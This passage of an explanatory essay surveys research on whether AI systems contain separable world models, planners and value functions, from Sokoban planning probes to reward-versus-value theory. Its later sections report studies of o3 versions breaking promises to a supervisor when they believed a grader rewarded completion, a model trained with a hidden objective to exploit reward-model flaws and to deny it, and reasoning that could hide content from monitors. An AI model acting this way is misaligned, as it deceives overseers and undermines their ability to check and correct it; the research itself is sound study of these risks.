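The method is to have the agent choose between two goals, such as making the door open at most 40 times in 100 pulls or making it open more than 40 times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, and varying the threshold shows where its choice switches. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the environment's rules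 with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues separately prove that the theorem does not extend to agents whose goals depend only on the result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing any bounds on the probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent may have a poor model of rare events, because the relative error can be very large when $P$ is small. The original proof also requires a fully observed environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

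Richens and colleagues prove that a policy that serves many long goals must encode a model of its world, though a policy with a single goal need not. This limits how far amortisation can go, but it doesn't show whether the model is a separate part. The procedure recovers the model from the policy's choices alone, so it works even when the parameters are secret, and it would give the same answer for a tree search, a tangled network or an enormous lookup table that made the same choices. Richens and colleagues also say they haven't proved that the agent plans with the model. Even though the model can be decoded, there may be no separate part containing it that anyone could remove.

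### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans. Several groups have done this using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The usual test case is an agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. The agent is a single recurrent network, trained with rewards, that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It is model-free, meaning that its code contains neither a world model nor a planner.

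In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of an eight-by-eight board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, and had 160 parameters, too few for the probe to solve the puzzle itself. These probes predicted far better than probes given the board directly.

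The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that was blocked. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the predictions became more accurate over those rounds.

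Bush and colleagues then changed the plans and found that the network uses them to choose its moves. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30 percent of cases, with large differences between vectors. In another 200 levels, they made the agent push a box the long way round in 56 to 81 percent of cases, against 4 to 32 percent with random vectors.

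In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested whether plans are stored in a separate part of the network. They studied a network of the same design and labelled its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. They judged that 59 channels stored future paths and 37 did other things. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels caused a 41.3 percent drop, so the larger number of path channels explains only some of the difference.

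This comes close to passing the damage test and also reveals a weakness of probes. Directly setting the agent-movement channels changed the agent's move in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent using an earlier probe for the same quantity. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

The parts found in this network don't line up with the boxes in Byrnes's diagram. The connections between path channels encode how a push moves a box, and they extend a route by about a square at a time. These connections are part of a world model, but the network also plans by using them to extend routes. The path channels hold the plan, and the strength of their activity works somewhat like a value estimate. Targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity that travels back along the route, and the stronger of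 two competing routes suppresses the other. Removing the planner would therefore mean removing much of the world model and the values as well.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider their network a real mesa-optimiser. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path activity doesn't include this penalty. The network usually takes short routes because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take a longer one. It meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser only if this value-like activity counts as an explicitly represented objective.

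Sokoban may be an unusually easy place to find a plan because the network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board, which gives plans an obvious location. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks with the original design.

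### Rewards and values inside language models

Pretraining doesn't reward a language model for reaching goals, but later training on people's preferences or on correct answers might produce something like a value function. If so, that function should track how well the model is doing.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a reward subsystem in models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a probe to estimate the chance that the model's answer would be right, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important. The probe worked about as well with under 1 percent of its inputs, which the researchers call "value neurons". Other neurons, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracked sudden changes in the chance of success, with activity that rose at a key insight and fell at a logical error.

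Value information could be present without a separate value part. Xu and colleagues cite a formula for an ideal agent that balances reward against keeping its choices varied:

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q^*$ is the value of the action, $V^*$ is the value of the situation, and $\tau$ sets how much the agent varies its actions. With $\tau=1$, an agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 must value them one unit apart. So the policy already contains the differences in value between actions, but not the overall chance of success. The value neurons predicted that chance, so finding them adds information.

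Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one early layer to zero, then tested the model on reasoning and on recalling facts.

| Test | Kind of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

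Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed the MATH500 score. Reasoning therefore seems to depend on a small reward system, but Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with positions that always hold very large values, and another probe might select different neurons. Each "neuron" here is also one position in the hidden state, which many parts of the model can read and write, so zeroing it may disrupt several processes at once. Damage also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long calculation than in a short factual answer.

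Other researchers have steered models along value-like directions instead of removing those directions. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. Steering along it changes the model's stated confidence and how often it backtracks. Training on preferences also shifts scores on this axis. The researchers trained 50 models to pick a particular word from a list, and the share of trials in which that word scored highest rose from 21 to 36 percent.

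*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in two large models that predicts which of two tasks they will choose, and pushing along it changes the choice. When the researchers gave a model an evil persona, the direction's response to tasks changed sign. This fits a learned evaluation that depends on context better than it fits a fixed reward function, which should score a task the same way whatever character the model is playing.

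In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) isolated a model's internal valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, from the surrounding text. They injected a valence pattern only into the intermediate numbers that the model stores as it reads, so the visible text was identical in all conditions. The model's later choices still shifted in proportion to the strength of the pattern. The effect was nearly absent in a model trained only to predict text, and it emerged during preference training, so the link between valence and choice seems to come from that training.

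These representations affect behaviour, but a network can also represent a value without acting on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) read the value of each possible action from the hidden states of language-model agents. In some positions, these values ranked the moves correctly when straight-path distance on the grid did not. Yet the agents did not reliably take the higher-valued action. A planner engineered to maximise that estimate would have taken it, so these agents have the value information without the connection that would make it a value function in Byrnes's sense.

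Engineers can connect a separate part to a model themselves. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a small estimator uses the model's hidden states to predict how well an answer will do, and training then uses those predictions. This avoids running a second large model to make them. The estimator is a separate part, but the information it uses is still mixed in with everything else the model computes.

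### Dividing a network by its connections

All of these studies started with a quantity and looked for it. An older approach was to divide the network first and ask later what the pieces do. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated networks as graphs, in which each neuron is a point and each connection has a strength. They then looked for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between, much like the rooms in Simon's building. Their measure was the normalised cut:

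$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $X_i$. The volume, $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so internal connections count twice. If two groups each have internal connections of total strength 10 and a link of strength 1 joins them, each volume is 21 and the n-cut is $1/21+1/21$, or about 0.1. If half of the total strength were between the groups instead, the n-cut would be 1.

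Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and measured the n-cut. A few strong connections can make any network look divided, so they also shuffled the connections within each layer and measured the n-cut again. If the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the arrangement of its connections mattered, not just their strengths.

The results were mixed. Large image classifiers were reliably more divided than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. In simple fully connected networks, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) made the groups more distinct. Pruning (deleting weak connections) did too, as judged by the absolute measure. But pruning didn't make small convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same filters everywhere, more divided than their shuffled copies. Networks that had to read two different digits and add them were more divided,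 relative to shuffled copies, than networks that saw the same kind of digit twice, so tasks that require some independent processing seem to encourage separate wiring.

The measure uses only connection strengths, so it can find a group of neurons that is weakly connected to the rest of the network but has no particular function. An earlier version of the work had the bolder title *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), but "clusterability" describes what the measure can detect more accurately than "modularity" does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested for specialisation by damaging groups of neurons and visualising what activated them, and found some evidence of it.

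*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) proposed a stricter test on individual connections. Researchers freeze a trained network's weights, learn which connections it needs for one subtask, and delete only those. If that subtask has its own module, the remaining network should fail at it but still perform the other subtask. A low n-cut can't show that a network would behave this way.

### The same picture from two different networks

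A network could also behave well and still be poorly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds the skull.

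One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues made the second by training a network of the same design, from random parameters, to reproduce the skull using gradient descent. The two networks produce images that look identical, but their internal structure differs greatly. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one parameter can make the mouth taller or shorter. The second network has no clear symmetry until its last layer, and changing any one parameter distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

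Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

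Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the copy was just as orderly, but in combinations of neurons that nobody had looked at. They tried another way of combining the neurons, and they changed the parameters in random directions, which doesn't depend on how the neurons are grouped. The copy's image still fell apart, while the Picbreeder skull still varied sensibly.

The result is harder to extend to large models. Kumar and colleagues' evidence includes a test of GPT-3, which correctly answered nine when asked to total three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. This suggests that GPT-3 lacked a single mechanism for adding, but such a mechanism could also fail if the model fed it the wrong numbers, and the test used very few trials on a 2020 model. Kumar and colleagues point out that such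 errors can disappear in larger models while the fractures remain, which makes the hypothesis difficult to test from behaviour alone.

Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the Picbreeder networks' sparse wiring, gave them new random parameters and trained them again. Some neurons became symmetric. When they removed near-duplicate neurons from an ordinary trained network, cutting it from 5,477 parameters to 343, more orderly features appeared. Three standard pruning methods didn't produce such features, even when they left the same number of parameters. The networks also needed the right number of layers, which varied from picture to picture.

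The search process may also affect whether distinct parts form. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that chose the pictures. Their network for drawing a skull was much less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, though it had no neat controls for features like the mouth.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but changed the score it optimizes. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed more regular features. They also tested the method on a transformer learning division in modular arithmetic. With ordinary training, the transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve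 new ones. Adding the compression reward cut the number of steps needed to solve new examples by a factor of about 12.

The ordinary transformer eventually learned the general rule, and regular patterns formed gradually inside it before it did. So gradient descent doesn't always leave a network fractured. But for tens of thousands of steps, the network had nearly perfect accuracy on its training examples without having learned the rule, so a low training error is weak evidence of good internal organisation.

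### Parts that follow the subject matter

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for distinct parts in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they made pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers.

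They then took the 0.1 percent of neurons most important for one task, replaced their activity with their activity from the other question in each pair, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent when the two tasks came from the same area and by 2.5 percent when they came from different areas. Language neurons were the most specialised. Disrupting them cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on everything else by less than half a percent.

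This is the best evidence so far that functional parts form in large networks without anyone planning them. Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons keeps different kinds of computation from interfering with each other, both when the model runs and when it learns. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Developers can also encourage such divisions. *EMO* (2026) does so by making all the text in a document share a pool of experts.

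The results count partly against Kumar and colleagues, because arithmetic problems written in different formats used many of the same neurons. But two tasks from the same area shared only 12.9 percent of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different areas, so many mechanisms could still be duplicated.

These are also not the parts that Byrnes describes. Knowledge of falling objects and knowledge of other people's feelings would both belong to his world model, but the models in the study store them in largely different neurons. The study had no separate category for planning or for judging how good an outcome is. Its results also suggest another explanation for Xu and colleagues' value neurons. If formal reasoning has its own neurons, damaging some of them would lower mathematics scores without affecting factual recall, whether or not those neurons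 had anything to do with reward. The two studies counted different things as neurons, so checking this explanation would require running both tests on the same model.

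## Where the reward sits and why it is not the system's goal

Xu and colleagues call the neurons they found a reward subsystem, but the models were no longer receiving any reward because training had ended. Researchers use "reward" loosely for at least four things, and inspecting one may reveal little about the others.

- The reward function is code that scores what happens while a system learns.
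- A reward model is a network that does the scoring when nobody can write down the rule. A chatbot's reward function may be a single line of code that sends each answer to a reward model and returns the result.
- The value function is the system's own learned estimate of the reward still to come.
- The goal is whatever the finished system steers towards, including in situations that its training didn't cover.

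Programmers can read and edit a hand-written reward function. They can also replace a learned reward model, but it is as hard to read as any other neural network. The value function and the goal both come from training rather than from code that someone wrote.

### A ladder, a platform and a slide

The Bellman equation connects reward to value. A value function is correct for an agent's policy if the Bellman update leaves it unchanged. When nothing happens by chance, this means

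$$V(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent in a playground can climb a ladder or go to the top of a slide. Climbing the ladder gives no reward but leads to a platform that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Going to the top of the slide gives a reward of 1 once, and then the agent slides down and gets no more reward.

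- Platform: $V=1+0.9V$, so $V=10$.
- Ladder: $V=0+0.9\times 10=9$.
- Top of the slide: $V=1+0.9\times 0=1$.

An agent that compared immediate rewards would choose the slide. One that compared values would climb the ladder only if the discount $\gamma$ were above one half, because the ladder is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the slide is worth 1. With a discount of 0.4, the ladder is worth about 0.67, so the slide is better. Someone who read only the reward code would find a 0 for the ladder and a 1 for the slide whatever the discount.

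These are the correct values, but an agent has to learn its estimates from experience. If they all start at zero and the agent happens to try the slide first, it will value the slide at 1 and the ladder at 0. Unless something makes it explore, it will never climb the ladder. The reward function would still reward reaching the platform, but the agent would have no tendency to go there.

### What it means for values to match rewards

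In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes argues that the value function and the reward function are bound to differ because they take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever programmers connect to it, such as a signal from a button, while the value function takes concepts from the world model. A person can like football only after acquiring the concept of football, although an unfamiliar pattern might still turn out to be rewarding. A person can also dislike the idea of an infinite universe, which no innate detector for pain or sweetness could evaluate.

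Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under the essay that nobody should want the two functions to be equal. The right value function is the one that solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model. His example was an agent that gets reward for being high up. Near the top of a slide, the reward is high but the value is low, because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

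Byrnes answered that it depends on how the planner uses the value function. For example, someone might put on their shoes because they imagine eating candy ten minutes later. The value function is then judging the imagined candy, so it should roughly predict what the reward function will do when the candy arrives. After many trips to the shop, putting on the shoes may become appealing in itself, because the brain has stored its value. Demski replied that even in the imagined trip, the reward function gives a number for each moment, while the value function gives one number for the whole plan, including the slump after the candy. If the planner could calculate every future reward, it could add them up and wouldn't need a value function.

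Byrnes conceded the point and changed his essay to compare the value function with the sum of the rewards. But he said a planner can't calculate future rewards exactly, since they may depend on something like whether a person will be pleased, so it has to use a learned prediction. Demski thought that learning the reward function was likely to cause problems, but he admitted that writing it by hand was too.

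His worry was wireheading, or taking control of one's own reward signal. An agent that wants the signal to be high has good reason to tamper with it, while an agent that judges imagined futures by its present standards has no special reason to. Byrnes thinks his design is closer to the second kind. At any given moment, the value function determines which plans are good, so it acts much like a utility function, a fixed scoring of outcomes. Reward is an outside process that changes this utility function from time to time. When the agent does something terrible, the process lowers the value of whatever motivated it. The agent could still come to want the reward signal for its own sake, as hedonists want pleasure, but it doesn't have to.

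The playground shows how slowly such editing can work. Suppose the programmers stop giving reward for the platform after the agent has learned the correct values. The agent still climbs up because it values the ladder at 9. If each update fully replaces the old estimate, every step on the platform lowers the platform's value by a tenth. It takes 21 steps before the agent values the ladder less than the slide.

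Demski found this picture reasonable but thought it would be hard to give an agent evidence that ruled out the wireheading interpretation of its rewards. He also proposed that a well-aligned value function should make predictions that are never catastrophically wrong, rather than predictions that are good on average. Byrnes suggested that even a distorted value function might be safe if it gave every catastrophic action a negative value and the agent did nothing whenever its best option had a negative value.

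### Outer and inner alignment

Byrnes uses these distinctions to divide the problem of giving an AGI the intended goals into two parts. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), he defines outer alignment as a match between the designer's intentions and the reward function, and inner alignment as a match between the reward function and the value function. A system with both tries to do what the designer intended.

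Suppose the designer rewards the agent for standing on the platform because the agent should fix a broken lamp there. If the agent climbs up and only stands there, it has learned the correct values for the wrong reward, which is an outer failure. An agent that never leaves the slide because it values the ladder at 0 shows an inner failure.

The terms come from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which used them for a different pair of gaps. In that paper, inner alignment is a match between the objective of the outer search and the objective of the optimiser it finds. For people, an inner failure in this sense would be a decision not to have children, while in Byrnes's sense it would be a desire that doesn't reflect the person's innate drives. Byrnes's meaning fits a system with separate parts, which has one gap between the intention and the reward code and another between the reward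 code and the learned values. The 2019 meaning fits a single black box that a search has produced with its own reward calculation inside, where there is also a gap between the score that guided the search and the reward that the search built.

Even with correct reward code, the learned values can go wrong. The learning rule can attribute a reward to the wrong cause. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date and took them for love when she was actually coming down with the flu. The meaning of a value can also change as the world model improves. An AGI that aims to do what its owner wants may later learn that people have contradictory wants, and nothing in its training determines which of them it should follow.

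A programmer who could write the intended goal perfectly in code would have little reason to use it as a reward. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack*, Byrnes asks why the programmer wouldn't delete the reinforcement learning and give the goal straight to the planner. People use rewards because they can't write the goal down, so the gap between reward and goal is part of the method. He also doubts that outer and inner alignment will have separate solutions, since a tool that could read the system's motives would help with both.

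### A language model after training

Developers usually tune a language model, freeze its weights and release it. Like the trained MuZero, the released model runs without its reward function. The company may collect ratings for a later round of training, but the released model does not learn from them. If the model has goals, they lie in its weights and in whatever instructions it has just read, so editing the reward code would not affect them.

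In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward works by strengthening whatever computations came before it. An agent rewarded for picking up trash may develop routines for recognising trash and seeking it out, without caring about reward. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The dispute prompted the post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* MuZero is a fairly good example of Branwen's point, because its search explicitly adds up predicted rewards. Turner's account better fits a policy without a planner.

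Language models complicate Turner's argument because they learn what reward is from pretraining, before anyone rewards them. Turner has acknowledged this and now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

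| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's choice depended heavily on its estimate of what a grader wanted. So a model's learned content can include a representation of the reward process that guides its behavior even when no reward is being given. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On a coding-style version of the test, that model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

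The method doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. The strength of the trend varied from test to test. A participant in the discussion of *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* points out that unconditional reward-seeking poorly explains how models behave in everyday use. This is compatible with the o3 results, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of input.

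### A reward that keeps running

The brain-like AGI Byrnes expects would keep its reward function switched on. He models that function on the brain's steering subsystem, described in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised in 2026). He compares the subsystem to the part of a tax program that attaches a form if the customer lives in California. The genome likewise specifies that a cold animal gets goosebumps and an underfed one starts getting rewards for finding food. Humans and squirrels may have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's may reward social status.

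The steering subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity, because those concepts are in the learned world model. It also can't use the visual cortex to spot a hawk, since the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent one. According to Byrnes, this is why the brain has a second visual system in the brainstem. In mice, this system detects an expanding dark shape overhead and directly triggers escape.

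Something therefore has to connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Asterisk describes Byrnes's proposal that circuits called Thought Assessors do this by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs at tickling because of an innate circuit for mild danger in a safe setting. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter could later respond to a joke, which the innate circuit alone could not recognise. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One of them predicts how good a thought is overall, and so acts as the value function.

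Unlike an innate drive, a goal such as getting out of debt comes from a long interaction between a person's drives and everything the person has learned. In an AGI, the drives would be whatever code the programmers put in the reward function slot. Some of this code may be there just to make learning work. For example, Byrnes expects an AGI to need a drive for curiosity, at least early on, even though nobody wants curiosity as a final goal. The slot could also hold a drive to increase a company's bank balance, or something like human social instincts if anyone worked out how to write them. Researchers have proposals for what to put there, but Byrnes doesn't consider any of them a solution.

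If the reward stays on after release, developers can correct a system by changing the code in the slot, and its values will shift over time. But an agent that understands its own learning could interfere with this process. People do this when they leave their phone across the room to avoid temptation, arranging their future rewards to suit a present goal. A language model with fixed parameters has no such process to influence during a conversation, but it could still behave in ways that affect its next round of training.

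### What the reward code can reveal

In a system with separate parts, an inspector can find and read the reward function. This is useful because small errors in it have large effects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, which gets +1 for winning and –1 for losing. If someone swapped the signs, training would produce a program that was extremely good at losing. An inspector could catch this quickly. The code also shows which sensors feed the reward, whether any term directly penalises a particular kind of harm, and whether the function runs after release.

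If the code calls a reward model, an inspector can read the code to find where the score comes from, but not what earns a high score. Even a fully readable rule doesn't determine what the system learns to want. Suppose the code subtracts a point whenever a checker catches a lie. A system that dislikes lying, one that dislikes getting caught, and one that wants the reward signal itself could all have identical training records. Watching the finished system doesn't show which goal it has either. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) explains that several reward functions can account equally well for the same behaviour, and proposes estimating a range of possible objectives together with the uncertainty about them.

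### A model trained to please a faulty judge

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places, and lower scores to any admission that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour.

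They then generated several answers to each question and used the number of flaws each answer exploited as its reward. They trained the model to prefer high-reward answers to low-reward ones, using 46 of the flaws and filtering out examples that involved five others. Finally, they had another AI system press the model to confess, and trained the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing.

The finished model exploited the five held-out flaws as well as the ones it had practised. These five were not part of the reward calculation, so an inspector could not have predicted the behaviour from reading it. The model had apparently combined what it learned about reward models from the documents with a learned tendency to please them. It almost never confessed to this under automated questioning, in 100 attempts at each setting, even when the questioner already knew the secret. In one published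 conversation, the assistant denies having a hidden agenda in the same answer where it writes that July has "31.0 days".

The training method mattered as well as the score. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a copy to imitate the high-scoring answers, it learned the habits it was trained on but exploited the held-out flaws less than before. Two models trained with the same scoring rule therefore generalised in opposite directions. The researchers suspect this was partly an accident of how they filtered the examples, and someone inspecting the scoring rule would have missed that too.

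The researchers did find a trace of the objective inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler components, and found one component that was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or by adding a decimal place. The same component was active on the invented documents. But in the original Llama it was active mostly on technical text, including chemistry, so its earlier meaning would have been a poor guide to its later role. The researchers ran no audit with human teams, so they don't know whether the component would have led anyone to the objective.

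The experiment shows that a model can have a goal its scoring rule doesn't contain, but the researchers planted that goal on purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. The goal may also have been narrower than "please the reward model". When the researchers put a news article in the prompt describing a new reward-model preference, the model followed it only slightly more often than a preference attributed to someone else.

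For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The agent was right 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58 percent with a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal states helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

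## What separate parts let an interpreter do

The AI agent in AuditBench had to find one hidden behavior in a whole language model, and tools that read the model's internal states helped it less than good prompts did. Known boundaries between parts could make such a search easier. An interpreter might know where to look, read what one part passes to another, run the world model alone to check what it predicts for a plan, or replace a part and see what changes.

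### Knowing where to look

A boundary helps by shrinking the search, as it did when Guei and colleagues attached their decoder to MuZero's hidden state.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) chose where a language model with 303 million parameters would learn to predict the word "California". A transformer passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer. Whenever the model was learning to predict "California", they let the training signal pass through only the first number in the list, across layers 6 to 18. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding to that number. Researchers who steer an ordinary model usually have to work out a value for every number in the list.

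Knowing where knowledge is stored doesn't tell an interpreter how to read it. World models also come in very different designs, so a tool built for one may not work on another. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface for inspecting them. A search confined to one part will also miss any related knowledge stored in another.

### Reading what crosses an interface

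If one part can affect another only by sending messages, someone who can read the messages knows everything the second part learns from the first. The online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that we should expect such messages to have a regular format, because two specialised systems that work together need a channel between them, and neither could use it if the format kept changing. A regular format can still be unreadable to people, as MuZero's hidden state is. Language models' messages are easier to read because they can be ordinary text.

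Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a monitor (a person or another program) can check it in advance. But the answer can also depend on internal numbers the model computed earlier, which may contain something it never wrote down. Two separate models that exchange only text come closer to passing the interface test, though the text could still carry a hidden code.

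Training can make written reasoning more or less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in some cases because of compression or direct pressure from a monitor. It then trained them to write reasoning that retained as much information as possible about their eventual output, which restored much of the lost monitorability. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the same training improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The training didn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the models had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

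A monitor has less to read when a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, and some researchers are removing the text to save computation. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are lists of numbers that the model never turns into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) sets out a way to measure what monitors lose from this. Researchers add a hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. This shows whether the model relied on the hint, so they can test monitors of written and latent reasoning against the same facts.

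People outside the company that runs a model often can't read its full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used. Anthropic could return full reasoning or a model-written summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A regulator who reads a summary depends on it to include whatever mattered in the full reasoning.

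### Running the world model alone

A separate world model could predict the results of a plan before anyone carried it out. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, recommends this for work where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, such as letting an agent use somebody's bank account. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ inside the model is

$$\hat\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat R(o_0,\dots,o_H,g)\;\middle|\;a_t\sim\pi(o_t,g),\;o_{t+1}\sim\hat T(o_t,a_t)\right]$$

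Here $g$ is the task, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ is its action. $\hat T$ is the learned model of what happens next, and $\hat R$ is a learned judge that scores the whole episode of $H$ steps. The calculation runs the policy many times inside the model and averages the scores. A safety inspector could use a judge that scores harm instead of success.

Yang's paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that this method would catch a dangerous plan. MuZero's model was least accurate for moves its policy rarely made, and an inspector would often want to ask about unusual plans.

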